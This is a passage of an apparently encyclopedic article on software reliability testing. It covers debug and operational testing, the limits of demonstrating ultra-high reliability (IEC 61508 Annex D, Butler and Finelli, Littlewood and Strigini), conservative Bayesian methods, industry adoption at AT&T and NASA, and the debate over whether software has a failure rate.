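Debug testing is therefore better whenever d is larger than q. If q is 0.001 and d is 0.01, the fault has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 500 operational tests and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 debug tests. But this advantage disappears if each debug test costs ten times as much to prepare and run as an operational test.

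With several faults, the expected chance of failure after debug testing is the sum of q_i(1 − d_i)^T over all faults, so it depends on which faults the tester is good at finding. A tester who is good at finding rare faults can keep reporting failures while hardly improving the program for users. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

In one of their examples, a program fails on 1.5 per cent of runs. One common fault accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and five rare faults account for 0.1 points each. The goal is a failure rate of 1 per cent, which requires removing either the common fault or all five rare ones. The team can run only six tests. Debug testers aim one at each fault, but the test aimed at the common fault has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it.

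| Testing method | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 6% |
| Debug, certain to find each rare fault | 100% | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance of finding each rare fault | 99.8% | 18% |
| Debug, 50% chance of finding each rare fault | 97% | 4% |

The debug testers in the last row are hundreds of times better than a random test at finding each rare fault, and they almost always find at least one fault. Operational testers usually find none, but they are still more likely to reach the goal.

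Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another example, a program has one common fault that debug testers find easily and 19 rarer ones that they seldom find. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves 0.00226 failures per run and operational testing leaves 0.00250. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, debug testing leaves 0.0019 and operational testing leaves 0.0007, because its random tests keep finding the rarer faults.

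These examples are invented, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also assume that testers notice every failure and that every repair is perfect. Frankl and colleagues mention preliminary findings suggesting that even debug testers who do better on average would get more variable results and more often deliver a very unreliable program.

Failures in debug testing do not give a direct estimate of failure intensity. Suppose a tester of the billing program distrusts the merge operation, gives it half of the tests and splits the rest equally between the other two operations. The tests will fail about 0.01 times per run, 35 times as often as runs in Office A. If the tester chose accounts at random within each operation, an engineer could correct for this by weighting each operation's failure rate by its share of Office A's runs. But a good debug tester also chooses accounts that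 seem likely to cause trouble. Nobody knows how much more common such accounts are in the tests than in the office, so the engineer can't tell how large the correction should be.

A growth model does not correct for tests that don't match real use. If testers try their best ideas first, failures will become less frequent as the ideas run out, even if the program has barely improved for its users. A long series of debug tests without a failure may mean that the program is reliable or that the testers were looking in the wrong places.

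A team can use both methods, for example by searching for faults first and then drawing random tests from the profile to measure what remains. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) studies such combinations.

### Rare operations, new products and changing use

Operational testing gives rare operations very few tests. If the team tests the billing program 500 times in Office A's proportions, only five of the tests will be merges. Merging causes 69 per cent of the office's failures, but five merges have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing a merge failure. All 500 tests together will produce no failures about 86 per cent of the time.

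Musa proposed running critical operations more often than they occur in the profile. With 100 merges, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises to 87 per cent. The engineer can still estimate Office A's failure intensity by multiplying the failure rate for merges by 0.01, their real share of use. Williams and Musa also advise testing every operation at least once unless it is both rare and unimportant.

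This helps with rare operations that are known to matter, but less with serious failures that depend on an unusual combination of circumstances. In a panel discussion reported by Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues in *Reliability Measurement*, James Yu of AT&T said that outages and other serious failures seldom occurred in testing. Frankl and colleagues measured the importance of a fault only by how often it causes failures, but pointed out that engineers could analyse each level of severity separately. A separate estimate for the most dangerous failures would need far more testing, because there are fewer of them to count.

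A new product has no users to observe, but Musa argued that before agreeing to pay for development, a company will usually have estimated how much people will use each function, although programmers may not know that the marketing department has these figures. When there are no data, Williams and Musa suggest giving the same probability to all the operations that seem unlikely, or using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. In *Systematic Operational Profile Development for Software Components*, Shukla, Carrington and Strooper combine usage data with assumptions about intended use to build profiles for components, which can be even harder to determine than profiles for whole systems.

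Musa claimed that even a profile with errors was far better than none. This is probably true for deciding what to test, but how much an error distorts a reliability estimate depends on which operations it affects. If Office A actually merges accounts in 3 per cent of runs instead of 1 per cent, and prints fewer bills, its failure rate is 2.4 times the estimate. If the same two-point error is in address changes, the failure rate is only 7 per cent higher than the estimate. Before testing, the team may not know which operations are unreliable. William Everett, also of AT&T, told the panel that some of his main difficulties came from not knowing how to model customers' use, rather than from gaps in the theory.

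Use also changes after release. Xue and colleagues list new configurations, training and avoiding known problems among the reasons a product's measured reliability changes over time. If Office B's staff learned to avoid merging and cut it from 20 to 5 per cent of runs, printing bills instead, their failure rate would fall from 0.0043 to 0.0013 without any repairs. It would rise again if new staff did not know about the problem.

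Williams and Musa recommend adding code to the product that records which operations people perform, so that the team can update the profile for the next release. The team can also use the new proportions to recalculate the failure rate across the operations it has already tested. This recalculation depends on people still performing each operation on the same sorts of input, and it cannot cover a newly added operation, which has no failure record.

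## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

A team with a fast, realistic test can show with high confidence that a program fails less than once in ten thousand uses. Some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take many thousands of years, and reliability growth models hardly reduce that time.

### Tests without a failure

A nuclear reactor has a system that shuts it down when something goes wrong. Engineers call each occasion when the system must act a "demand", and describe its reliability by the probability p that it fails on a demand. If demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is again (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np) when p is small.

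Suppose p has to be below 0.001. A system with a p of exactly 0.001 would get through 1,000 demands without failing 37 per cent of the time, so 1,000 successes are weak evidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a system that misses the requirement would pass at most 1 per cent of the time. Setting exp(−np) equal to 0.01 gives

n = −ln(0.01)/p ≈ 4.6/p

or about 4,600 demands. For 95 per cent confidence, n is about 3/p, or 3,000 demands. The same formulas work for a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands and failure intensity in place of p.

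A system that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. A system twice as reliable as required has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one about 44 times as reliable has a 90 per cent chance. Engineers can allow one failure only if they lengthen the test to about 6,600 demands and nobody changes the program after the failure.

A system can pass a test at 99 per cent confidence and still have a much lower than 99 per cent probability of meeting the requirement. Suppose that 99 out of 100 programs each fail on average once in 1,000 demands, and the other never fails. If each program is tested on 4,600 demands, about one of the 99 will pass by luck, along with the perfect one. A program that passes is then about equally likely to be the perfect one or one of the 99.

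### The figures in Annex D

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) includes these formulas in Annex D of part 7 of IEC 61508, its standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. The IEC (2000) gives the following amounts of failure-free experience for existing software.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Demands for 95% | Demands for 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours for 95% | Hours for 99% |
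|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Each figure is 3 or 4.6 divided by the lower end of the band. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) divides by the upper end instead and gets figures a tenth as large. By this method, the 46,000 demands that Annex D requires for level 3 would be enough for level 4, so an engineer who quotes a level should also say which end of the band the test was meant to reach.

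One copy of a program would take about 525,000 years to run for the 4.6 billion hours needed for level 4. Annex D lets engineers add up the hours from several sites, provided that every site runs the identical version, uses it in a similar way and has an effective system for reporting failures. A thousand sites running continuously could reach the 4.6 million hours for level 1 in just over six months, but they would need about 525 years for level 4.

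*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reports that many developers want to just "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a level of reliability. The arithmetic is easy, but its conditions are hard to meet. One condition, as in operational testing, is that future inputs must occur with the same probabilities as past ones. Ladkin describes programs that stop doing their normal job and enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred at the old sites but sometimes occurs at a new one, millions of failure-free hours at the old sites do not show how the program will behave at the new one.

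The environment can also affect a program's reliability in ways that nobody suspects. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Annex D recommends its method particularly for operating systems, but Ladkin considers applying it to them nearly infeasible. An operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started, so a whole run from start-up to shut-down counts as one test, and the same sequence of inputs is very unlikely to recur. The method suits a reactor protection system much better, because it can return to the same initial state after every demand. Voting on the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November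 2026. That edition revises Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples.

### One failure in a billion flights

In 1993 Butler and Finelli worked out what such formulas imply for aircraft. They took a requirement that a system have at most a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. If engineers tested a system that exactly met this requirement and stopped at the first failure, the test would last 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Projects could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant aircraft system.

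Even these figures understate the testing needed, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. For 99 per cent confidence, the engineers would need 4.6 × 10^10 hours without a failure, or 525 years of running 10,000 copies at once.

A growth model can also require impractically long testing, even though it can use all the failures that occurred while programmers were improving the program. Butler and Finelli tried this with program A1 from Nagel and Skrivan's experiments, assuming that it processed ten inputs a second. The requirement then allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. According to their fitted line, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that probability, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

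The growth model saves so little testing time because it forecasts the failure rate only one repair beyond the version tested. Before testers find fault 23, the program fails about 3.4 times as often as the requirement allows, so finding that fault takes almost a third as long as waiting for the finished program to fail. Including the waits for the first 22 faults, the total is about 450,000 years, compared with 1.14 million for testing the finished program directly.

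For the six programs in the original experiments, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these figures assume the straight line continues far beyond the data. For A1, the lowest failure probability in the data was nearly 300 billion times the target.

Faster testing can shorten the test for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test ten inputs a second, the expected test time for the same requirement is only 1.3 years. But flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Butler and Finelli also expected systems with less frequent inputs to take longer to process each one, and noted that someone or something must check every answer.

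### Diminishing returns

The same difficulty appears at much lower levels of reliability. Littlewood gives the figures below for a command and control system, using a growth model to estimate the mean time to failure at each stage. The last column divides the total testing time by that estimate.

| Failures so far | Total testing (seconds) | Mean time to failure (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
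| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Testing time rose almost twelvefold between the first row and the last, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If the trend continued, the system would need roughly ten years of running time to reach a mean time to failure of one day.

Failures become rarer as a program improves, and since testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, later repairs improve reliability less. Littlewood reports this pattern in every data set his research centre had analysed. He also describes a system in real use that had improved to about one failure per hundred hours after several hundred failures. He could not tell whether its failure rate would approach zero or level off, with new faults appearing as fast as programmers removed old ones.

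### The last repair

Littlewood considered another problem more serious for safety systems, because it applies at any level of reliability. Each time a program fails, programmers change it, and the change may introduce a new fault. The earlier failure times were recorded before the change, so they contain no information about the new fault.

Past repairs may show how often a repair introduces a new fault, but the resulting estimate is not very reassuring. Suppose a growth model puts a system's failure probability at 0.0001 per demand, and one repair in fifty introduces a fault that affects one demand in a hundred. The risk from the last repair is then 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002 per demand, twice the estimate for the whole system. Most growth models leave this risk out because they either assume that repairs are perfect or average the effect of bad repairs over the long run.

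A cautious engineer can treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last change. The engineer then gives up the growth model and again needs 4.6/p failure-free demands, restarting the count after every repair. Such a test is feasible when the reliability requirement is modest. Littlewood reports that engineers ran one on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, and says that 46,000 demands are needed for 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability of 0.0001.

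### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's with a more general argument. They used Bayesian reasoning to show that after t0 hours without a failure, a system has only an even chance of running another t0 hours without one.

To see why, start by treating every failure intensity λ as equally likely. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t0 exp(−λt0). Averaging exp(−λt), the chance of running for t more hours, over this distribution gives

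P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0/(t0 + t)

After a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for that long again without failing is one-half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of getting through a ten-hour flight is 99 per cent. Reducing the chance of failure on that flight to 10^-9 requires about 10^10 failure-free hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

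Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other kinds of evidence could close the gap. One idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others would outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail on one demand in 10,000 and do so independently, both will fail on one in 100 million. In experiments, however, versions did not fail independently. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some demands are harder for everybody. If each version fails on one in a thousand of the hardest tenth of demands and on no others, both fail on one demand in 10 million, ten times as often as independence implies.

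They also found limits to arguments based on good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence allowed stronger claims, but these were still several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications required. They concluded that society could decline to use such systems, accept them with limited confidence, or set less demanding requirements and debate openly how much risk was acceptable.

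These limits concern what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. Littlewood emphasised that some systems have since proved extremely reliable in use. But confirming such reliability can also take a long time. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 300 years to accumulate 4.6 billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message of the article they had submitted about twenty years earlier was still valid. Requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability no worse than 10^-9 per demand, compared with 10^-7 for Sizewell B.

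The main technical change was that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. If 10,000 computers each simulate flights at a thousand times real speed, they can complete 10^10 hours in about six weeks. But the simulation has to be trustworthy. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of omitting a condition that makes the software fail on one flight in 10,000, that possibility alone adds 10^-7 to the risk per flight, a hundred times the total allowed.

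Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4 or 10^-5, on what engineers can demonstrate, although people often cited them as having done so. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect and what they already know about similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini also responded to engineers who thought it futile to estimate the probability of failure from design faults and wanted better development practices instead. They argued that saying one practice is better than another means saying that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability.

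### Adding other evidence to the tests

If testing alone is not enough, engineers need a sound way to combine test results with what they know from inspecting the code, proving parts of it correct or working on similar systems. Bayesian statistics can do this in principle, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Experts find it hard to give even one or two of these probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few they are willing to state, and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

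The method can test an informal argument that people seem to have used at Sizewell B. They were fairly confident that the protection software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so they proposed to claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked when such an argument is justified. Let y be the failure probability in the expert's claim and x the expert's doubt that the claim is true. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

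y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 0.00001, the worst-case failure probability is about 0.01, which is the 1 per cent doubt plus the 0.00001 bound. This is ten times too high to support a claim of 0.001. Lowering the bound hardly helps, because nearly all of the total comes from the doubt. To claim 0.001 on judgement alone, the expert would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

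Test results change this quickly, because a system that fails on every demand cannot pass even one test. The next table continues the example and shows the worst case still consistent with the expert's belief after a series of successes. The last column shows the result for someone with no expert knowledge, who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Successful demands | Worst case with the expert's belief | No expert knowledge |
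|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.000047 | 0.0098 |
| 4,600 | 0.000011 | 0.00022 |

After 4,600 successes, the possibility that adds most to the risk is that the expert is wrong and the system fails on about one demand in 4,400. A system that fails much more often would probably have failed the test, and one that fails much less often would add less to the risk.

Including the expert's belief makes the result about twenty times lower, but the tests cannot confirm that the expert deserves this much trust. A system with a failure probability of 0.0001, ten times worse than the expert thinks likely, would have a 63 per cent chance of passing all 4,600 demands. If the expert had been 99 per cent sure only that the failure probability was below 0.0001, the worst case after the same test would be about 0.0001, nine times higher than with the original belief. The method makes conservative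 assumptions about anything the expert leaves unspecified, but it includes no check on the beliefs the expert does state.

Some later work concerns the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a particular environment. Perfection is a realistic hope only for fairly simple programs. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, Zhao (2016) developed conservative methods for supporting claims about this probability with failure-free tests, evidence about the development process and formal proofs. These methods sometimes give very pessimistic results. Zhao suggests that such results could serve as a warning to engineers and regulators when someone reaches a stronger conclusion by less careful reasoning.

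A probability of perfection is especially useful for a system with two parts, either of which can make the plant safe. Littlewood gives the example of a complicated main system that fails on one demand in 10,000 and a simple backup that has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Testing that claim directly at 99 per cent confidence would take 4.6 million demands.

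Expert confidence that software is perfect can greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate its reliability, but the reduction may still not be enough for a single system with an extreme requirement. Suppose experts give aircraft software a 90 per cent probability of being perfect and say nothing about how often it would fail otherwise. Engineers would need about 39 million flights without a failure to bring the worst-case chance of failure on the next flight down to 10^-9, compared with about a billion if they started with no expert knowledge. With a 99 per cent probability of perfection, they would need 3.7 million flights. A single aircraft making ten-hour flights would need about 4,200 years of flying time to complete them.

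A belief that software is perfect can support a stronger conclusion about its whole life. Software with a 90 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however many flights it makes. But in the worst case, failure-free flights cannot raise that 90 per cent, because an imperfect program might fail too rarely for any feasible test to detect. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as proofs, and engineers need to know how often that evidence is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

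## Who adopted the models, and who rejected them?

Telephone and space engineers used reliability growth models to plan tests and to help decide when to release software. The committee behind the main standard for airborne software did not accept such models as evidence, and in 2015 a panel advising the US Department of Defense found them of little use for prediction. Much of the difference comes from what each group needed to show, since a rough forecast can help a manager schedule testers but cannot establish that an aircraft is safe.

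Lists of adopters make the models look more successful than the evidence supports. Cusick names 22 organisations that used software reliability engineering "effectively", including Hitachi, Ericsson and the US Marine Corps. He took the list from Musa, a leader in spreading the methods, and it includes no details of projects, decisions or results. Tandem Computers is on the list, although Wood found that models based on calendar time gave no credible predictions there. AT&T and the Space Shuttle programme left better records.

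### AT&T's telephone switches

Cusick reports that AT&T's first electronic switching system was supposed to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, counting both hardware and software failures. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988), a Bell Laboratories paper, applied the Musa-Okumoto model to later switches, which had several million lines of code. The aim was to judge when software was ready to install and how much support AT&T's customers would need afterwards.

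AT&T's William Everett described similar uses in a panel discussion reported by Sheldon and colleagues. Projects used the models to track system testing and to estimate how much more testing they needed to reach a target. Everett argued that managers who had no measure of quality from the customer's point of view still traded quality against cost and delivery dates without realising it. His colleague James Yu recommended forecasting the remaining faults to plan support staffing. For new projects with few failures to analyse, he suggested borrowing parameters from older projects.

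Mistakes in these forecasts were affordable. If a manager planned support for 40 faults and customers found 60, AT&T could add staff.

AT&T made software reliability engineering an official "Best Current Practice" in May 1991. Musa writes in *Software reliability-engineered testing* that a practice usually had to show large, documented benefits on eight to ten projects to earn this status. Two boards of senior managers and about 70 project managers reviewed the proposal. The company approved five of the 30 practices proposed that year.

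This is good evidence of adoption, because managers had to look at results from particular projects. It is weaker evidence that growth models produced the benefits, because AT&T's projects also used operational profiles and reliability targets. Jensen reports that the company had also changed how it built the software for the Definity switch.

Motorola's results are similarly hard to interpret. Ralph Brettschneider told the same panel that his group had used reliability methods on hundreds of releases, and that reported defects per thousand lines of released code had fallen by a factor of a hundred in four years. He credited reliability measurement "plus other initiatives". He used a simplified method to estimate how many defects remained and how much testing it would take to find them. He considered confidence intervals almost worthless because software projects varied in too many ways.

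Estimates of remaining faults are often very inaccurate, as they were with the Jelinski-Moranda model, so an engineer who ignores the margin of error takes a risk. But an estimate with a consistent bias can still help a company with many releases, such as Motorola, compare each one with the last.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's main flight software controlled its engines, steering and landing. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes how IBM, and later Loral, maintained about 420,000 lines of flight code, plus 1.4 million lines for building and testing it. Four computers ran identical copies and compared results every few milliseconds. This protected the crew if a computer broke down, but not against software faults, which all four copies shared. NASA therefore had a separate backup system, which no flight had needed by the time of the report.

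IBM tried several growth models on a history of about 100 failures, making predictions from the data available on six dates between 1986 and 1989. According to Schneidewind and Keller, in *Applying Reliability Models to the Space Shuttle*, Schneidewind's own model was the most accurate. Its predictions were slightly pessimistic, at about 15 per cent below the actual average time between failures.

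The model closely resembles Goel and Okumoto's, but an engineer can leave out early data that no longer reflect current testing. If the analysis starts at interval s, the expected number of failures from then until the end of interval t is

F(t) = (α/β)[1 − exp(−β(t − s + 1))]

where α is the failure rate at the start and β controls how quickly it declines. The expected number still to come is (α/β) exp(−β(t − s + 1)).

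Schneidewind (1992), in *Applying reliability models to the maintenance of Space Shuttle software*, used this formula to decide when to stop testing. For each of three modules, he fitted the model to the first 20 periods of testing, each 30 days of continuous running, and calculated when only 0.1 per cent of the module's expected failures would remain. The table compares his predictions with what happened.

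| Module | Failures in first 20 periods | Further failures predicted | Further failures seen | Stop testing after period | Last known failure in period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.95 | 1 | 52.9 | 64 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.51 | 2 | 54.0 | 44 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.65 | 4 | 63.0 | 66 |

The forecasts were good for the first two modules, but the third failed more than twice as often as predicted. The stopping rule did less well. The model gave each module only about a 1 per cent chance of failing after its stopping time, yet two of the three did. The first module's last failure came about 11 months of running time after its stopping time. Engineers who refitted the model as testing continued might have chosen later stopping times.

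In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (1997), Schneidewind later proposed releasing such software only if the expected number of remaining failures is less than one and the predicted time to the next failure is longer than the mission. Shuttle managers used the same threshold of one remaining failure.

These conditions are modest for a spacecraft. After 20 periods, the first module in the table had an expected 0.95 failures remaining. With its β of 0.13 per period, the chance of a failure during an eight-day mission would be about 3 per cent. Many such failures would be trivial, because Schneidewind's severity scale runs from threats to the crew down to problems no user would notice. But the rate is about 1.7 × 10^-4 failures an hour, far above the 10^-7 or 10^-9 that the National Research Council noted testing could not demonstrate within the software's lifetime.

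NASA had reasons besides the models to trust its software. For every fault, the contractor recorded which lines were wrong, how long the fault had existed and why nobody had found it sooner. Programmers then looked for similar faults and corrected the weakness in their process that had let the original one through. NASA spent six to nine months checking each release before it flew. Schneidewind described reliability models as one of several tools, of which experience and judgement were perhaps the most important.

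### What made these projects suitable

AT&T and NASA maintained their products for many years, so they could use records from one release to make decisions about the next. The Shuttle's software changed often, but engineers counted failures separately for each release and could tell new code from old. They also knew how long the software had run, because it ran around the clock in tests, training and flight. Astronauts rehearsed their missions on it, which made its future use unusually predictable.

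Few projects kept such good records, even in the space industry. In *Applying Reliability Models More Effectively*, Lyu and Nikora (1992) studied test failures from the Voyager, Galileo and Magellan spacecraft. Most of these projects had not systematically recorded testing time, so Lyu and Nikora assumed that testers ran the software for about the same number of hours each week. They also found that engineers had no reliable way to tell in advance which of more than 40 models to trust. They therefore averaged the forecasts of an optimistic model, a pessimistic one and one that could err in either direction, which worked well on their data.

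Statistical evidence can be sufficient even for a nuclear reactor if the reliability target is modest. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) explain in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that the main software protection system at Sizewell B needed a failure probability no higher than 0.001 per demand, because the plant had other protections, including a hard-wired backup. Engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by testing the finished software, without using a growth model.

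### Two safety standards

The IEC accepts statistical evidence in IEC 61508. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), part 3 recommends testing with statistically chosen inputs, most strongly for validating systems at the strictest safety level. Annex D of part 7, which includes a table of failure-free hours and demands, is optional guidance.

Even people who favour statistical evaluation have doubts about the annex. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing critical systems, says the annex's conditions are so strict that the guidance is "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". Engineers cannot safely relax the conditions a little, because a small change in the inputs can make a program follow a completely different path.

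The chapter also describes a limit that the British nuclear industry places on claims for a system with a simple backup that may be perfect. Engineers may not claim a probability below 10^-5 for a fault that affects both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement. If multiplying the risks of the two parts gives a failure probability of 10^-6, adding the 10^-5 minimum raises it to 1.1 × 10^-5, most of which comes from the limit.

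RTCA, an American organisation, took a stricter position in DO-178C, its 2011 standard for aircraft software. Engineers assign each piece of software a level that determines which development and checking objectives it must meet. DO-178C warns that meeting the objectives for a level does not give the software a failure rate, so an engineer cannot enter one into a safety calculation as they would for a pump.

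RTCA also warned about methods that predict reliability from "developmental metrics", such as software structure and the rate of finding defects. It gave no guidance on them because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This warning covers growth models fitted to failures found during development. It doesn't clearly cover a long failure-free test of a finished program under realistic conditions, which needs no data from development. Daniels and Tudor therefore go too far when they cite these passages as a rejection of statistical techniques for software in general.

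### The National Research Council's verdict

In 1992, according to Sheldon and colleagues, some parts of the US Department of Defense required contractors to measure software reliability. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) concluded that growth models had "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development, and advised the department to use other methods for such predictions.

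The panel's main objection was that software does not improve steadily, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. This is a strong objection to models that assume perfect repair, but a weaker one to Littlewood and Verrall's, which allows a repair to make a program worse. The panel also objected that models based on time ignore differences in how people use a program and what hardware it runs on. Those differences complicate any estimate of reliability, including one from a long test of the finished product.

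Two practical objections are harder to answer. Many developers now write automated tests and keep working until the program passes them all, which leaves no failures for a growth model to analyse. Developers also usually can't measure the failure rate in real use until it is too late to correct the software cheaply. The panel based its argument on these general problems and did not compare growth models' forecasts with outcomes.

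It preferred models that use measurements of the code and of the people who write it. Code churn is the amount of code that programmers add, change or delete. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so each added decision increases it. Dependencies show which parts of a program rely on others. An analyst can combine these measures using a method like logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into the probability that a module contains a fault.

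These models can work before testers have seen any failures, and the panel cited some encouraging results. One model used data from the first release of a large telephone system to classify modules in the second, and misclassified 21 per cent of them. In the programming tool Eclipse, 71 per cent of the components that used the compiler's code were prone to failure, compared with 14 per cent of those that used code for the graphical interface. In a study at the telecommunications company Nortel, a model based on the connections between developers who had worked on the same code picked out 20 per cent of files, which accounted for 58 per cent of failures.

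But most of these results concern where faults are, whereas a growth model forecasts how often the whole program will fail. Knowing that a module probably contains a fault helps a manager decide where to send testers. A customer can't use it to predict how often the program will fail, because faults in the same product can cause failures at very different rates, as Adams's data from IBM showed. The panel noted that nobody can directly measure how prone software is to failure before people use it, and warned that results from one organisation might not apply to another. Measures of software structure are among the methods that RTCA had refused to credit four years earlier.

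### Does software have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor objected to statistical evaluation more generally. They accepted that uncertainty about inputs might look random, but argued that common models wrongly assume every run has the same chance of success. Mathematicians call a series of independent trials with that property a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini replied in a letter, and Peter Ladkin replied in a longer article, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022).

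Daniels and Tudor give as one example a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs. The counter cannot go higher than 65,535, and the program gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero. An engineer could see 65,535 successful runs in a row, and the next run would be certain to fail.

Ladkin answers that engineers must first define a trial, including the state in which it starts. If they clear the memory before each trial, as they can with a reactor shutdown device, the counter always starts at zero and earlier runs have no effect on later ones. Otherwise, the trials are not a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini add that in 1997 they published methods for software with stored state.

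This answers the example, but stored state remains a limitation for software that runs for months without a restart. Daniels and Tudor say that running a million copies for an hour each is different from running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin replies that a million trials are much the same either way, which is true if every trial starts with cleared memory. But if a counter overflows after 1,000 hours of continuous running, a million one-hour runs will never reveal the fault.

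Daniels and Tudor's best-known example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They say that an engineer would have "a high degree of confidence" in the software the day before it failed.

Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because a proper test would sample from all the dates on which people will use the program. Ladkin similarly argues that the date is an input to the program, and that tests on past dates give little evidence of how it will behave on future ones.

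By the usual formula, 35,040 failure-free hours show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the program fails less than about once in 11,700 hours. Its true average of one failure every four years is well within that limit. The serious error comes from adding together the hours of copies that share a calendar. A thousand copies would accumulate 35 million hours, which would seem to show less than one failure in 11.7 million hours, but they would all fail on the same day.

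Calling this misuse is fair if the engineers know that the program uses the date, but they may not. Ladkin himself mentions a ship's radar that failed when experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals, because the manufacturer didn't know that one small component used them. Engineers can't deliberately sample a condition they don't know about. This is Daniels and Tudor's strongest objection, though it also applies to the mathematical proofs of correctness they favour, since those depend on assumptions about the environment too.

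Their argument about clustered faults is weaker. They cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80 per cent of components had no known defects, so finding one fault in a component makes it more likely that the component has others. Ladkin does not see what this has to do with a Bernoulli process. He is right about a program that nobody is changing, because its chance of failure depends on how often inputs trigger its faults, wherever they are. Clustering matters more to growth models, many of which assume that faults act independently. It could also help testers decide where to look next.

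Stored state and unknown inputs can make a particular model invalid, and the leap-day calculation mostly shows a model used badly, but none of these examples shows that probability is the wrong way to describe software failures. Daniels and Tudor accept that a Bernoulli process may suit a simple safety interlock with no stored state. They also agree with their critics that testing before an aircraft enters service cannot demonstrate the extreme reliability it needs.

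The two sides disagree about what should replace such a demonstration. Daniels and Tudor propose mathematical proof where practical, supported by testing. They cite a trial in which three methods each found all 48 errors planted in car software. A proof-based tool, made by the company Tudor works for, was 60 to 80 per cent faster and found one extra error. This is evidence that the tool saves time, but not that the resulting software rarely fails.

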